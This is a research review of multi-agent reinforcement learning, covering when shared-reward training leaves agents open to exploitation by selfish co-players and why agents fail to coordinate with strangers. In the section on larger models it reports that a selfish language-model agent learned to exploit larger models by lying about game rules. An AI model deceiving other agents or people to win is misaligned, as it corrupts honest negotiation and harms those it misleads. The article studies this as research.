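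Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, in self-play. Agents in one version learned from their own points, and agents in the other learned from the sum of both players' points. The researchers repeated the training eight times and tested each pairing over 256 games per training run. The table gives the average points per round, with the row player's score first.

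| | Column is team-trained | Column is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is team-trained** | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Row is selfish** | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Two owners choosing between these agents would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed would give them almost no reason to choose a selfish agent, which earned only 0.7 more against a team-trained agent than a second team-trained agent did. Fear would give them a much stronger reason, because an owner facing a selfish agent would lose 10 points a round by sending a team-trained agent instead of a selfish one.

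The objective explains only part of this loss. Suppose an agent that maximises the sum perfectly faces a co-player that always claims everything. With the winning hand, the agent would claim all ten coins, receive five and earn 50 points. With the losing hand, it would claim none, because the coins are worth more to the other player. It would average 25 points a round, and its co-player would average 52.5. The agent's owner would therefore lose 2.5 points a round from the objective alone, compared with sending a selfish agent.

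The real team-trained agents earned 17.5, another 7.5 points less. If they held the winning hand about half the time, they must sometimes have claimed fewer than ten coins with it. That is a mistake even under the shared reward, because it gives coins to the player who values them less. The combined score was 68.1, whereas a perfect sum-maximiser would have brought it to 77.5.

The team-trained agents most likely made these mistakes because they had only ever negotiated with partners that gave way when they should. The selfish agents probably didn't trick them with false messages, since selfish agents had learned in self-play to report their hands honestly and then claim all the coins. Piche and colleagues did not train any agents on the summed reward with selfish partners, so they can't say how much of the loss such practice would remove.

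They also tested a game without messages, in which the players divide hats, books and balls and can see each item's value to both of them. Here the cooperators followed a fixed rule instead of learning. They claimed everything they valued more than the other player did, nothing that the other player valued more, and half of anything that both valued equally. Against defectors, who always claimed everything, the cooperators earned 68.3 a round and the defectors earned 141.7. Two defectors playing each other earned 82.5 each.

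The cooperators were applying their rule correctly, so a lack of practice can't explain this result. The objective doesn't fully explain it either, because the rule was more generous than maximising the total requires. When both players value an item equally, one of them can claim all of it without changing the total.

Piche and colleagues mainly proposed a different training method that produces reciprocal agents. These agents lost much less to selfish co-players in Trust-and-Split, earning 26.2 against 30.0.

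### Cooperating without seeing the other side's reward

Morri and colleagues found a similar weakness in an agent that was not trained on shared reward. Their agent observes only its own reward, but it learns to predict how its co-player will respond to each action. It then estimates what it would earn if the two players swapped places, and adds this to its own expected reward. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same payoffs, the added term estimates the co-player's reward, so the agent approximately maximises a weighted sum of both players' rewards.

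Morri and colleagues first tested a version that always uses this cooperative objective. It played three repeated games with a standard learner, which maximised its own reward using a common algorithm called PPO. The last column of the table shows what each standard learner earned when two of them played together.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Standard learner facing it | Each of two standard learners |
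|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the running example. The cooperator earned roughly what an agent would earn by cooperating in every round while its co-player defected in about three rounds out of four. Compared with mutual defection, the cooperator's owner was only 0.3 worse off, while the standard learner's owner was 2.7 better off.

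In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together get 4 each, and two who forage get 2 each. If only one hunts, the hunter loses 1 and the forager gets 3. A selfish player therefore does best to hunt when its co-player reliably hunts. The cooperator earned less than its co-player, but more than a standard learner earned with another standard learner. Its results varied widely, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. So an agent can earn less than its selfish co-player and still be a good choice for its owner.

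In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a whole number from 2 to 10. If both name the same number, they both get it. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 10, either could get 11 by naming 9 instead. Repeating this reasoning leads to the only equilibrium, where both name 2.

The combined payoff is always twice the lower number. If the co-player names 7, for example, an agent that also names 7 gets 7, and so does the co-player. If the agent names 10 instead, it gets 5 and the co-player gets 9. The total is 14 in both cases, so a shared reward gives the agent no reason to prefer 7, the choice that protects its owner.

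Morri and colleagues attribute the exploitation to the objective, because it makes the agent put its opponent's welfare ahead of its own. They therefore built a reciprocal version of the agent that switches to defecting when its co-player doesn't cooperate.

The unconditional cooperator did better in a small two-player version of Clean Up. It and a standard learner earned an average combined reward of 18, compared with 14 for two standard learners. But the standard learner's average harvest also rose from 40 apples to 100, and Morri and colleagues don't report how many apples the cooperator picked. The pair therefore gained, but the cooperator's owner may not have. The result also comes from only five runs, which varied widely.

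### Selfish strangers in larger groups

Concern about exploitation predates language-model agents. In the 2021 Melting Pot experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained agents in 21 games using three learning algorithms. They trained one version of each algorithm on individual reward and another on the group's average reward, except in purely competitive games, where that average is always zero. Each agent trained for a billion steps with others learning alongside it.

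The researchers separately trained the unfamiliar co-players that these agents would meet in the tests, rewarding them for particular kinds of behaviour. For some co-players, they combined several learned behaviours using simple rules.

On average, team-trained agents scored lower than selfish ones in these tests. Leibo and colleagues attribute part of the difference to self-play, in which team-trained agents learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. They also blame the credit-assignment and lazy-agent problems, which can make an agent less competent whoever it plays with. The average therefore doesn't measure exploitation alone. In Clean Up, one of the exceptions, only team-trained agents learned to do significantly better than chance.

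One game, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, allows a closer comparison. Agents walk around collecting items that stand for cooperation or defection. When two agents interact, the mix of items each has collected determines their payoffs. The table gives the average return of the agents under test, as a range across the three algorithms. In the last two rows, two strangers joined six of these agents.

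| | Trained on individual reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Only familiar players** | 7.1 to 7.3 | 18.6 to 22.8 |
| **With two cooperating strangers** | 10.7 to 10.8 | 11.9 to 13.8 |
| **With two defecting strangers** | 7.0 to 7.4 | 6.2 to 6.6 |

Two defecting strangers erased the whole advantage of team training, even though team-trained agents still made up three quarters of the group. The team-trained agents earned slightly less than the selfish agents, whose returns hardly changed. Team-trained agents' returns also fell sharply when the two strangers cooperated, so defection wasn't the only problem.

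The team-trained agents could have protected themselves without giving up cooperation. Each player had its own colour, so they could have learned to recognise and avoid the two defectors and deal with each other instead. The shared reward would favour this as long as each meeting uses up time, because two cooperators produce a higher total than a cooperator and a defector. Their failure to do it seems to come more from a lack of exposure to defectors than from the objective.

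Leibo and colleagues also measured the strangers' returns in tests with at least as many strangers as agents under test. On average, the strangers earned more alongside team-trained agents than alongside selfish ones. In Chicken, their returns were also slightly more unequal, probably because only some strangers found a team-trained agent to exploit.

Being in the majority sometimes protected team-trained agents. In one version of Harvest, 16 players gather apples in rooms that take two players to defend. When ten agents under test played with six hostile strangers, team training gave higher returns than selfish training with two of the three algorithms (47.6 against 36.0, and 52.1 against 38.7). When four agents under test played with 12 hostile strangers, team training gave lower returns with all three algorithms, ranging from 21.8 to 52.6, compared with 71.5 to 102.4 for selfish training.

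More recently, Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on shared reward with agents trained on individual reward in nine games, averaging the results for each mixture over 30 episodes. They found fear in six of the games, meaning that an agent did better with the selfish policy than with the team-trained one when some co-players were defecting.

The lone defector that did so much damage in the open version of Harvest tended to pick the last apple in a patch, after which no more could grow there. The team-trained agents had learned to leave apples on the trees, and they generally picked even less when a defector was present. In a version where walls divided the orchard into two rooms, one defector did less damage because, after stripping one room, it had to find the entrance to the other. The harm a defector can do therefore depends on how easily it can reach what others have saved and on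 how the others were trained.

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026) describes a similar danger in groups of language-model agents managing a common resource. When all the agents cooperated, the resource lasted for all 12 rounds and no one overused it. Uncooperative behaviour of any kind could make the system collapse within one to seven rounds. This suggests that a few defectors can also seriously threaten groups of language models, though it does not show that shared reward caused the weakness.

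### Does practice with selfish partners help?

The best way to separate the two causes would be to train agents on the same summed reward, some with selfish partners and some without, and compare them. An early experiment on contract negotiation comes close to this design. In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent had its own positive and negative values for the clauses and could score at most 12 points. The agents exchanged up to 30 offers and received a small penalty if they failed to agree.

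A selfish agent's reward was the number of points it scored. A prosocial agent also received its own points, but only if both agents scored above zero and no other deal could have raised one agent's score without lowering the other's. Otherwise, it received a penalty. This differs from a summed reward because, among the deals that meet both conditions, a prosocial agent still prefers those that bring it the most points.

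Sunder and colleagues trained some prosocial agents with prosocial partners and others with selfish ones, then had each kind negotiate with a selfish agent it had not encountered before. The table gives average scores as a share of the 12-point maximum. It also includes a selfish agent trained with a prosocial partner.

| Agent | Its score | The unfamiliar selfish agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial, trained with a prosocial partner** | 0.44 | 0.75 |
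| **Prosocial, trained with a selfish partner** | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Selfish, trained with a prosocial partner** | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Practice with a selfish partner reduced the gap by about a third, from 0.31 to 0.20. The remaining gap is what one would expect if the prosocial objective itself made the agent more willing to give way. But the experiment's objective was less generous than the sum of the agents' rewards, so the result can't show how much practice would help an agent trained on shared reward.

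Both prosocial agents still scored higher than the selfish agent did against the same opponent. Two selfish agents that had not trained together reached a deal only 59% of the time, while the prosocial agents did so at least 90% of the time. Giving way can therefore benefit an agent's owner when the alternative is no deal. The prosocial agents' opponents benefited much more, but that doesn't matter to an owner who cares only about its own payoff.

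Tests with 38 people gave a similar result. Each person negotiated three times with each kind of agent and received a reward for outscoring it. The two kinds of prosocial agent averaged 0.57 and 0.58, almost as much as the selfish ones, which averaged 0.58 and 0.61. People did much better against the prosocial agents, scoring 0.57 and 0.62 compared with 0.39 and 0.44 against the selfish agents.

Training with more varied opponents can also change how selfish agents learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained with a mixed pool of opponents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents trained with only one other learner ended in mutual defection. But not every kind of variety has this effect. When Piche and colleagues trained selfish language-model agents against earlier versions of themselves, the agents still became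 greedy in every game.

### Larger models and larger groups

The language model that Piche and colleagues trained on summed reward has about seven billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Larger models are trained on a great deal of text about cheating and bargaining, so they may recognise a defector without having played against one in training. This could reduce mistakes caused by a lack of exposure, but even a model that recognised a defector would still give way to it whenever this raised the total reward, if the model maximised that total.

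Size alone doesn't seem to protect a cooperative model from exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish seven-billion-parameter agent against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes lied about the rules, for example by saying that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. A similar agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

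Neither victim had been trained on summed reward in this game, and both were 2025 models set to reason only briefly. Stronger models that reason longer might notice the lie. The selfish agent also had many chances to practise against one fixed opponent. An owner's agent could face the same risk if competitors can buy access to the model behind it and train against it in private.

Two-player games also leave open how agents would fare in larger groups. With only one co-player, an agent knows who defected and can direct its response at that player, which Morri and colleagues give as a reason for restricting their method to two players. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning the river to punish a defector also harms everyone who cooperates, which lowers the shared reward further. But a larger group may also let an agent avoid the defector and find a better partner. The team-trained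 agents in Melting Pot did not learn to do this, but they were small networks that had never met a defector in training.

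## Why can team-trained agents fail with unfamiliar partners who mean well?

In Melting Pot's eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, team-trained agents earned much less when two strangers joined them. This happened even when the strangers cooperated, so selfishness can't explain it. Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits, and a well-meaning stranger may have different ones.

### Private conventions

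Suppose two players each choose red or blue at the same time. Both get 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't. Two teams train separately, and one settles on red while the other settles on blue.

| | Partner from the red team | Partner from the blue team |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent from the red team** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent from the blue team** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each team gets the best possible score on its own, but a mixed pair gets nothing. Nothing in the game favours either colour, so a team's choice depends on chance early in training, and two separately trained teams will clash about half the time. A different reward wouldn't help, because the players' payoffs are always equal and adding them up only doubles the numbers. The problem is self-play, which lets a team settle on an arbitrary choice, or convention, that outsiders can't know.

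Conventions can be much more elaborate than a colour. In the card game Hanabi, players share a single score of up to 25, see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other limited hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents that averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. One agent named a colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

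### Training for strangers

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately trained agents to work together the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, uses the fact that some features of a game are interchangeable, such as red and blue in the matching game or the card colours in Hanabi. In each training episode it relabels these features at random for each agent, so that one agent's red may be its partner's blue. Self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected reward J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

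the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

In the two-colour game, every policy, including always picking red, now matches the partner's choice half the time. Other-Play can't produce agreement when the options are truly interchangeable, but it helps when one stands out. Hu and colleagues give the example of two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, so they get 1 together but an average of 0.11 with a separately trained partner. Other-Play agents all choose the tenth lever and get 0.9 with each other, even if they were trained separately.

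In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged. When the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable, the score with separately trained partners reached 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 when playing with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

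Other-Play requires designers to agree on a training method, much as shared reward requires owners to agree on a reward. Hu and colleagues prove that in these games, if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an owner can gain by breaking an agreement to train on shared reward.

The designers may not need to share code for their agents to work together either. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 11 working versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details and tested them in Yokai, a cooperative card game. Agents scored 4.89 with separately trained partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

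Agents find it harder to coordinate with a partner who doesn't share their conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained with one recent method score 24.4 in Hanabi when paired with separately trained agents of the same kind, but only 4.4 when paired with a program that follows conventions popular among human players.

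In research on ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins partners with whom it has no agreement and has never trained, and works out during play how they behave. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for varying the teammates but not the task. Their agent remembers how past teammates and opponents behaved and uses the relevant memories to adjust its policy. It did better than earlier methods with unfamiliar teammates and opponents in a battle game, a cooking game and Melting Pot.

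### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The cooking game Overcooked was for years a standard test of coordination with strangers. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that agents failed in it mostly because strangers led them into situations that had never come up in training, and that conventions had little to do with it. They therefore designed new kitchens in which experience of more situations isn't enough. In some of them, the partners have to form a convention while they play.

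The table gives average scores in one of these kitchens, as Chirra and colleagues report them. Scores can be negative.

| Method | With its own partner | With a separately produced partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 145 | −81 |
| **Self-play with more varied situations** | 161 | −55 |
| **Other-Play** | 121 | −3 |
| **Training with a varied set of partners** | 35 | 6 |
| **Programs by GPT-6 Astra** | 161 | 155 |
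| **Programs by Claude Fable 5.1** | 174 | 172 |

For the last two rows, Chirra and colleagues gave a language model a description of the game and two hours to write a program that would work with independently produced partners. The model could test its program only against itself. The finished programs played without further help from the model, and they also worked well with programs written by other companies' models. Knowledge that the models share from their training data may have helped. Memory of the benchmark is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of its six kitchens.

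The results depended heavily on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues instead told the models to maximise the score with their own partner, the more capable models scored higher but also had a larger gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Greater ability made the models better at whichever goal they were given, including this one, which produces private conventions.

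*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows how language models can go wrong when they choose their moves directly. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can signal by switching on a light, which doesn't affect the score, or subtract 5 by removing a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they are strangers, Bob can't know what the light means, so a guess is worth 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each model considered its own reading the natural one.

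Both models consistently removed the wall once they were given a short text setting out general principles for coordinating with strangers. Written conventions helped in Hanabi too. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 when paired with the program that follows human conventions, and 20.3 once the model had a description of those conventions. The convention-following program scores 21.1 with a copy of itself.

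All these games are fully cooperative, so they test only coordination. In a social dilemma, agents have to coordinate while some may also be tempted to defect.

### Fixed roles

Agents can also learn a division of labour that works only in the group where they learned it. Suppose five agents train together in Clean Up until one always cleans and four always harvest, and the group does well as long as it stays together. If we then fill each of the five places by drawing one of these agents at random, as Melting Pot does, the same agent can appear more than once. The chance of drawing no cleaner is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and in those games the river fills with pollution and the apples stop growing. The chance of drawing exactly one cleaner is only 41%.

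Melting Pot's universalization test, in which every player runs the same policy, exposes this weakness. Leibo and colleagues found such a failure in a game where players carry molecules to keep two chemical cycles running. One type of agent did well with its training partners and in other tests but scored poorly when every player ran a copy of the same agent. Some of these agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest. They had trained on individual reward, so specialisation doesn't require shared reward.

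A group can still divide the work and pass the test if its members choose their jobs during play. An agent that cleans when nobody else is cleaning and harvests otherwise would be useful in almost any group. Shared reward gives agents a reason to learn this behavior, but only if they sometimes train in groups where a job is left undone.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) describe earlier agents with shared reward that did the prosocial work no matter how radically their group changed between episodes. They regard this as a failure to learn a general policy, and they tested whether a mixture of motives would prevent it.

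They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. Each agent earned its own reward minus a penalty that grew as the split between its reward and the others' average moved away from a target. They expressed the target as an angle: 0° for all the reward going to the agent itself, 45° for an equal split, and 90° for an altruist, with all the reward going to the others. All 30 agents had the same target in uniform populations, while targets differed in varied ones. The table compares the uniform altruists with the most altruistic of the varied populations. An equality score of 1 means every agent received the same amount.

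| | Total reward, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up | Equality, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform, all 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Varied, average 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists had the highest total return of any population in Harvest, but a few agents received most of it. Because all the agents wanted to give, some had to take, and a minority specialised in doing so. McKee and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the median agent's return. Across all populations, this averaged 27.8 in varied populations and 15.8 in uniform ones in Harvest. In Clean Up, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2.

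These figures don't isolate the effect of variety. A third of the uniform populations were entirely selfish, which lowers their average, and no uniform population had a target of 75°. Varied populations with an average target of 45° or less earned almost nothing in Clean Up, so mixing motives doesn't help much unless many of the agents are quite altruistic. The agents also met only members of their own population, so McKee and colleagues tested how agents cope with changing groups, which is easier than coping with strangers.

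### What does a high Melting Pot score measure?

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Team-trained agents again scored lower overall than selfish ones, although they did best in several games, including Clean Up, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one cooking test, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent. The trained agents interfered with their competent partners, while the random agent stayed out of the way.

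A good score can therefore come from something other than skill at cooperating. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Beyond the high score*, an analysis of a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams entered agents for 51 unseen tests. The organisers had labelled each test with the social abilities it required, such as following a convention, returning favours or forgiving. Tešić and colleagues used these labels to estimate how likely each entry was to succeed when a test required a given ability, and when it required none.

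The top entries stood out mainly in tests that required none of the abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and reciprocating. The winning team wrote its policy by hand for the particular games in the contest.

An average over many of the benchmark's tests can therefore reward general competence, or knowledge of the games, more than cooperation. This is weaker evidence about the agents, because an agent that scores high where no social ability is needed may still have such abilities, and because the labels were crude. Some abilities appeared in only a few tests, and three of them appeared in exactly the same ones, so nobody could tell them apart. Tešić and colleagues also left out abilities whose presence was associated with higher scores, and their model predicted some entries' results poorly. An owner choosing an agent would learn more from its results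 with the kinds of partner it is likely to meet than from its rank.

### What can varied partners teach?

Training with varied partners should help most with failures caused by unfamiliar situations and fixed roles. For example, an agent that has often been in groups without a cleaner has had the chance and the reason to learn to clean.

Training with varied partners helps less with conventions. In the two-colour game, an agent that trains with equal numbers of red and blue partners still matches a new partner only half the time, because it has to choose before it sees what the partner does. If the game repeats, the agent can learn to watch its partner, but two agents that start with different colours and each copy the other's last choice will swap colours forever. They need a way to break the tie, such as each switching with a probability of one half until they match. *Grounded Joint-Attention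 Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes another way, in which agents observe what their partners are attending to and converge on the same choice.

In larger games, the designer also has to guess which conventions unfamiliar partners will use. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi, but the agents did not score highly with separately trained partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with more diverse partners often fails to make agents reliable with new ones.

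Training with varied partners also doesn't change the agent's objective. A team-trained agent that recognises a co-player is shirking at the river will still do that co-player's share of the cleaning if that raises the total number of apples.

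## When is a shared reward still the better tool?

### One owner for all the agents

When one owner controls every agent in a game, shared reward trains the agents on the owner's objective, so the critics' objection doesn't apply. The agents' private conventions do no harm as long as the team stays together, although a separately trained replacement may not fit in.

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team of this kind. Several agents work together on a radiology report, and all of them learn from one reward for the finished report. This makes it hard to tell which agent helped, so the researchers also tried giving every agent except the one that assembles the report a reward meant to isolate its own contribution. The reports then scored slightly worse on clinical measures. But the task is structured and has few steps, and longer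 tasks may need more precise feedback.

### Stag Hunts

Shared reward can also help separate owners when risk, rather than temptation, keeps their agents from cooperating. The standard example is Stag Hunt, where each player chooses between hunting, which succeeds only if the other player also hunts, and playing safe. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column hunts | Column plays safe |
|---|---|---|
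| **Row hunts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays safe** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If one player hunts, the other does best to hunt too, so this game involves no greed, but it does involve fear, because a player who hunts alone gets nothing. Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. Which one they reach depends on how likely each thinks the other is to hunt.

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts. A selfish agent's expected reward is 4p from hunting and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from playing safe. Hunting is better when 4p > 2 + p, so the partner must be more than 2/3 likely to hunt.

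An agent that maximises the sum of both players' rewards gets 8 if both hunt, 3 if only one does and 4 if neither does. If the other player hunts with probability p, the agent expects 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p from hunting and 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p from playing safe, so it hunts whenever p is above 1/6.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give a general formula for this threshold. Suppose an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of α and its own a weight of 1 − α. It hunts if p is above

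p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c),

where h is the payoff for hunting together, m for both playing safe, g for hunting alone and c for playing safe beside a hunter. Setting α to 0 gives the selfish threshold of 2/3, and setting it to 1/2 gives the sum-maximiser's 1/6.

The threshold falls to zero at α = 2/3, when the agent cares twice as much about its partner's payoff as about its own. Above that weight, the agent would hunt even if it were certain its partner would play safe, and hunting would then lower the total from 4 to 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore recommend weights of no more than one half. An agent with such a weight gives up some of its own payoff only when doing so raises the total.

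These thresholds matter because untrained agents act roughly at random. If each hunts half the time, two selfish agents are below their threshold of 2/3 and tend to drift towards playing safe, while two sum-maximisers are well above theirs and tend to drift towards hunting. Once the sum-maximisers hunt reliably, their owners have no reason to regret the training, since hunting is also the best selfish reply to a hunter.

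### When only one player is prosocial

An owner can gain from training a prosocial agent even if the other owner trains a selfish one. Suppose each agent starts out thinking its partner has a 1/2 chance of hunting, plays its best reply, and revises its estimate as it watches its partner. At first the prosocial agent hunts and the selfish one plays safe. The prosocial agent therefore lowers its estimate, and will stop hunting if it falls to 1/6. The selfish agent raises its estimate, and will start hunting when it reaches 2/3. If both estimates move at the same speed, the selfish agent switches first, because its estimate has to move by only 1/6 and the other's by 1/3. The prosocial agent's owner gets 0 in each round until then and 4 in each round afterwards, compared with 2 in every round if both had played safe.

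Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with pairs of simple learning agents. Hunting together earned each agent 2, playing safe always earned 1, and the loss for hunting alone varied. A selfish agent should hunt only if its partner is likely enough to hunt too. For a prosocial agent, which maximises the pair's total reward, that threshold is exactly half as high, whatever the loss. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed that a pair would end up hunting.

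A single prosocial agent had less influence in some larger groups. It had little effect when every agent played with every other. But in a star-shaped network of five, where four agents played only with the one in the centre, a prosocial agent in the centre made the whole group much more likely to hunt.

In a third group game, five players each chose how much effort to put into a project, and the lowest effort determined everyone's benefit. The players coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five were prosocial and the project was very valuable. A player who raises its effort alone lowers its own reward and helps nobody, so adding up the rewards gives it no reason to do so.

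Peysakhovich and Lerer also built longer games with a similar structure, in which two agents move around a five-by-five grid. One is called Harvest, but it isn't the orchard game of that name. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1, and when either agent picks a mature plant, both get 2. A single prosocial agent raised returns in this game. Agents moving at random often come across mature plants, and when one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too.

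A single prosocial agent helped little in a second game, where a stag chases the nearest agent. An agent that touches the stag alone is gored and loses points, but if two agents touch it together, they earn 5 points each. Early in training, the agent being chased usually runs into the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. Two prosocial agents did better because each also had a reason to keep the other from being gored.

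The benefit to a lone prosocial agent does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, a selfish learner that notices its partner hunting earns more by joining in. In the running example, defecting always earns a selfish agent 1 more, so it won't cooperate even if it is sure its partner will. The prosocial agent keeps cooperating and its owner keeps getting 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn about this, and add that even in Stag Hunt an owner should prefer a selfish agent if the partner won't adapt.

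The Melting Pot tests, in which the strangers no longer learn, support this second warning. In an eight-player Stag Hunt, Leibo and colleagues placed one agent among seven strangers. The table shows the range of the agents' average returns across three learning algorithms.

| | Trained on individual reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Only familiar players** | 26.8 to 29.8 | 25.4 to 41.6 |
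| **Among strangers who mostly hunt** | 29.8 to 34.2 | 16.4 to 20.9 |
| **Among strangers who mostly play safe** | 20.8 to 28.6 | 2.4 to 6.6 |

Team-trained agents did very badly among strangers who played safe. They also did worse among strangers who hunted, so their generosity was not the only problem. Selfish agents had done fairly well in training in this version of the game, so shared reward had less room to improve results.

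Language-model agents can get stuck in the safe equilibrium too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), 90% of runs of a repeated Stag Hunt ended with both agents playing safe, and the average reward was 1.30. When one agent was a "shaper", trained to influence how its co-player learned, both agents consistently hunted stag and earned about 3.96 each.

Selfish agents can also reach the better equilibrium by giving each other part of their rewards. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) objects that shared reward requires someone with the power to make every agent prosocial. When selfish agents could instead choose whether to give, they learned to hunt together more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to early gifts, which soften the loss from hunting alone. In a one-move game an agent always earns more by keeping its reward,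 so the gifts stop once the agents have settled on an equilibrium. By then both are hunting out of self-interest. Owners who can't agree on a shared reward may therefore still be able to get their agents to cooperate in a Stag Hunt.

### Cooperation that is hard to discover

In some games, agents fail to cooperate because they never learn how. Clean Up tempts agents to free-ride, but cooperation is also hard to learn there because cleaning earns no direct reward and the resulting apples appear later, somewhere else. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents playing among themselves earned nothing with any of the three algorithms. Team-trained agents earned an average of 36.9, 72.8 or 188.6 each, depending on the algorithm, and were the only ones to learn policies significantly better than chance.

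This advantage mostly held in the six tests that included unfamiliar co-players. With two of the algorithms, team-trained agents outscored selfish ones in all six. With the third, selfish agents scored higher in three. Selfish agents averaged as much as 330.6 in one test, so some of the unfamiliar co-players must have been cleaning the river. An owner who can count on others to clean may do well with a selfish agent, but a group of only selfish agents gets no apples.

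In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) explain how sharing rewards helps agents discover useful work that earns no reward itself. In their example, visiting one place earns nothing but releases a reward at a second. An agent on its own gets 0 at the first place and has to work out later that the visit mattered. If it shares rewards equally with a teammate at the second place, it gets half of the teammate's reward while still at the first, so it learns sooner that going there is worthwhile.

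In a version with two extra places that never gave any reward, a single agent reached only 25.2% of the highest possible reward, while a team of two reached 66.5%. The single agent had nobody to exploit, so temptation can't explain its failure. However, the task was harder for the single agent, because it had to keep moving back and forth, while two agents could each stay in one place.

Unconditional generosity may also work better than punishment when coordination is the main difficulty. In CleanUp-Lite, the small two-player version of Clean Up, Morri and colleagues paired a standard selfish learner with either their unconditional cooperator, which pursues its own estimate of the summed reward, or their reciprocal agent.

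| Standard learner's partner | Combined reward | Apples the standard learner picked | Dirt the standard learner cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another standard learner** | 14 ± 5 | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 18 ± 5 | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 |
| **Reciprocal agent** | 16 ± 2 | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 |

The reciprocal agent seems to have got more cleaning out of its co-player than the unconditional cooperator did, yet the pair earned less on average. Part of the reason may be that it punishes by zapping the other player, who is then out of the game for five rounds and can't clean. During training it tried to zap about 60,000 times, compared with 31,000 for the unconditional cooperator. The ranges overlap heavily and there were only five runs of each pairing, so which version earned more could easily be due to chance. The same unconditional cooperator was badly exploited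 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting requires no skill and the only difficulty is temptation.

### How much sharing is best?

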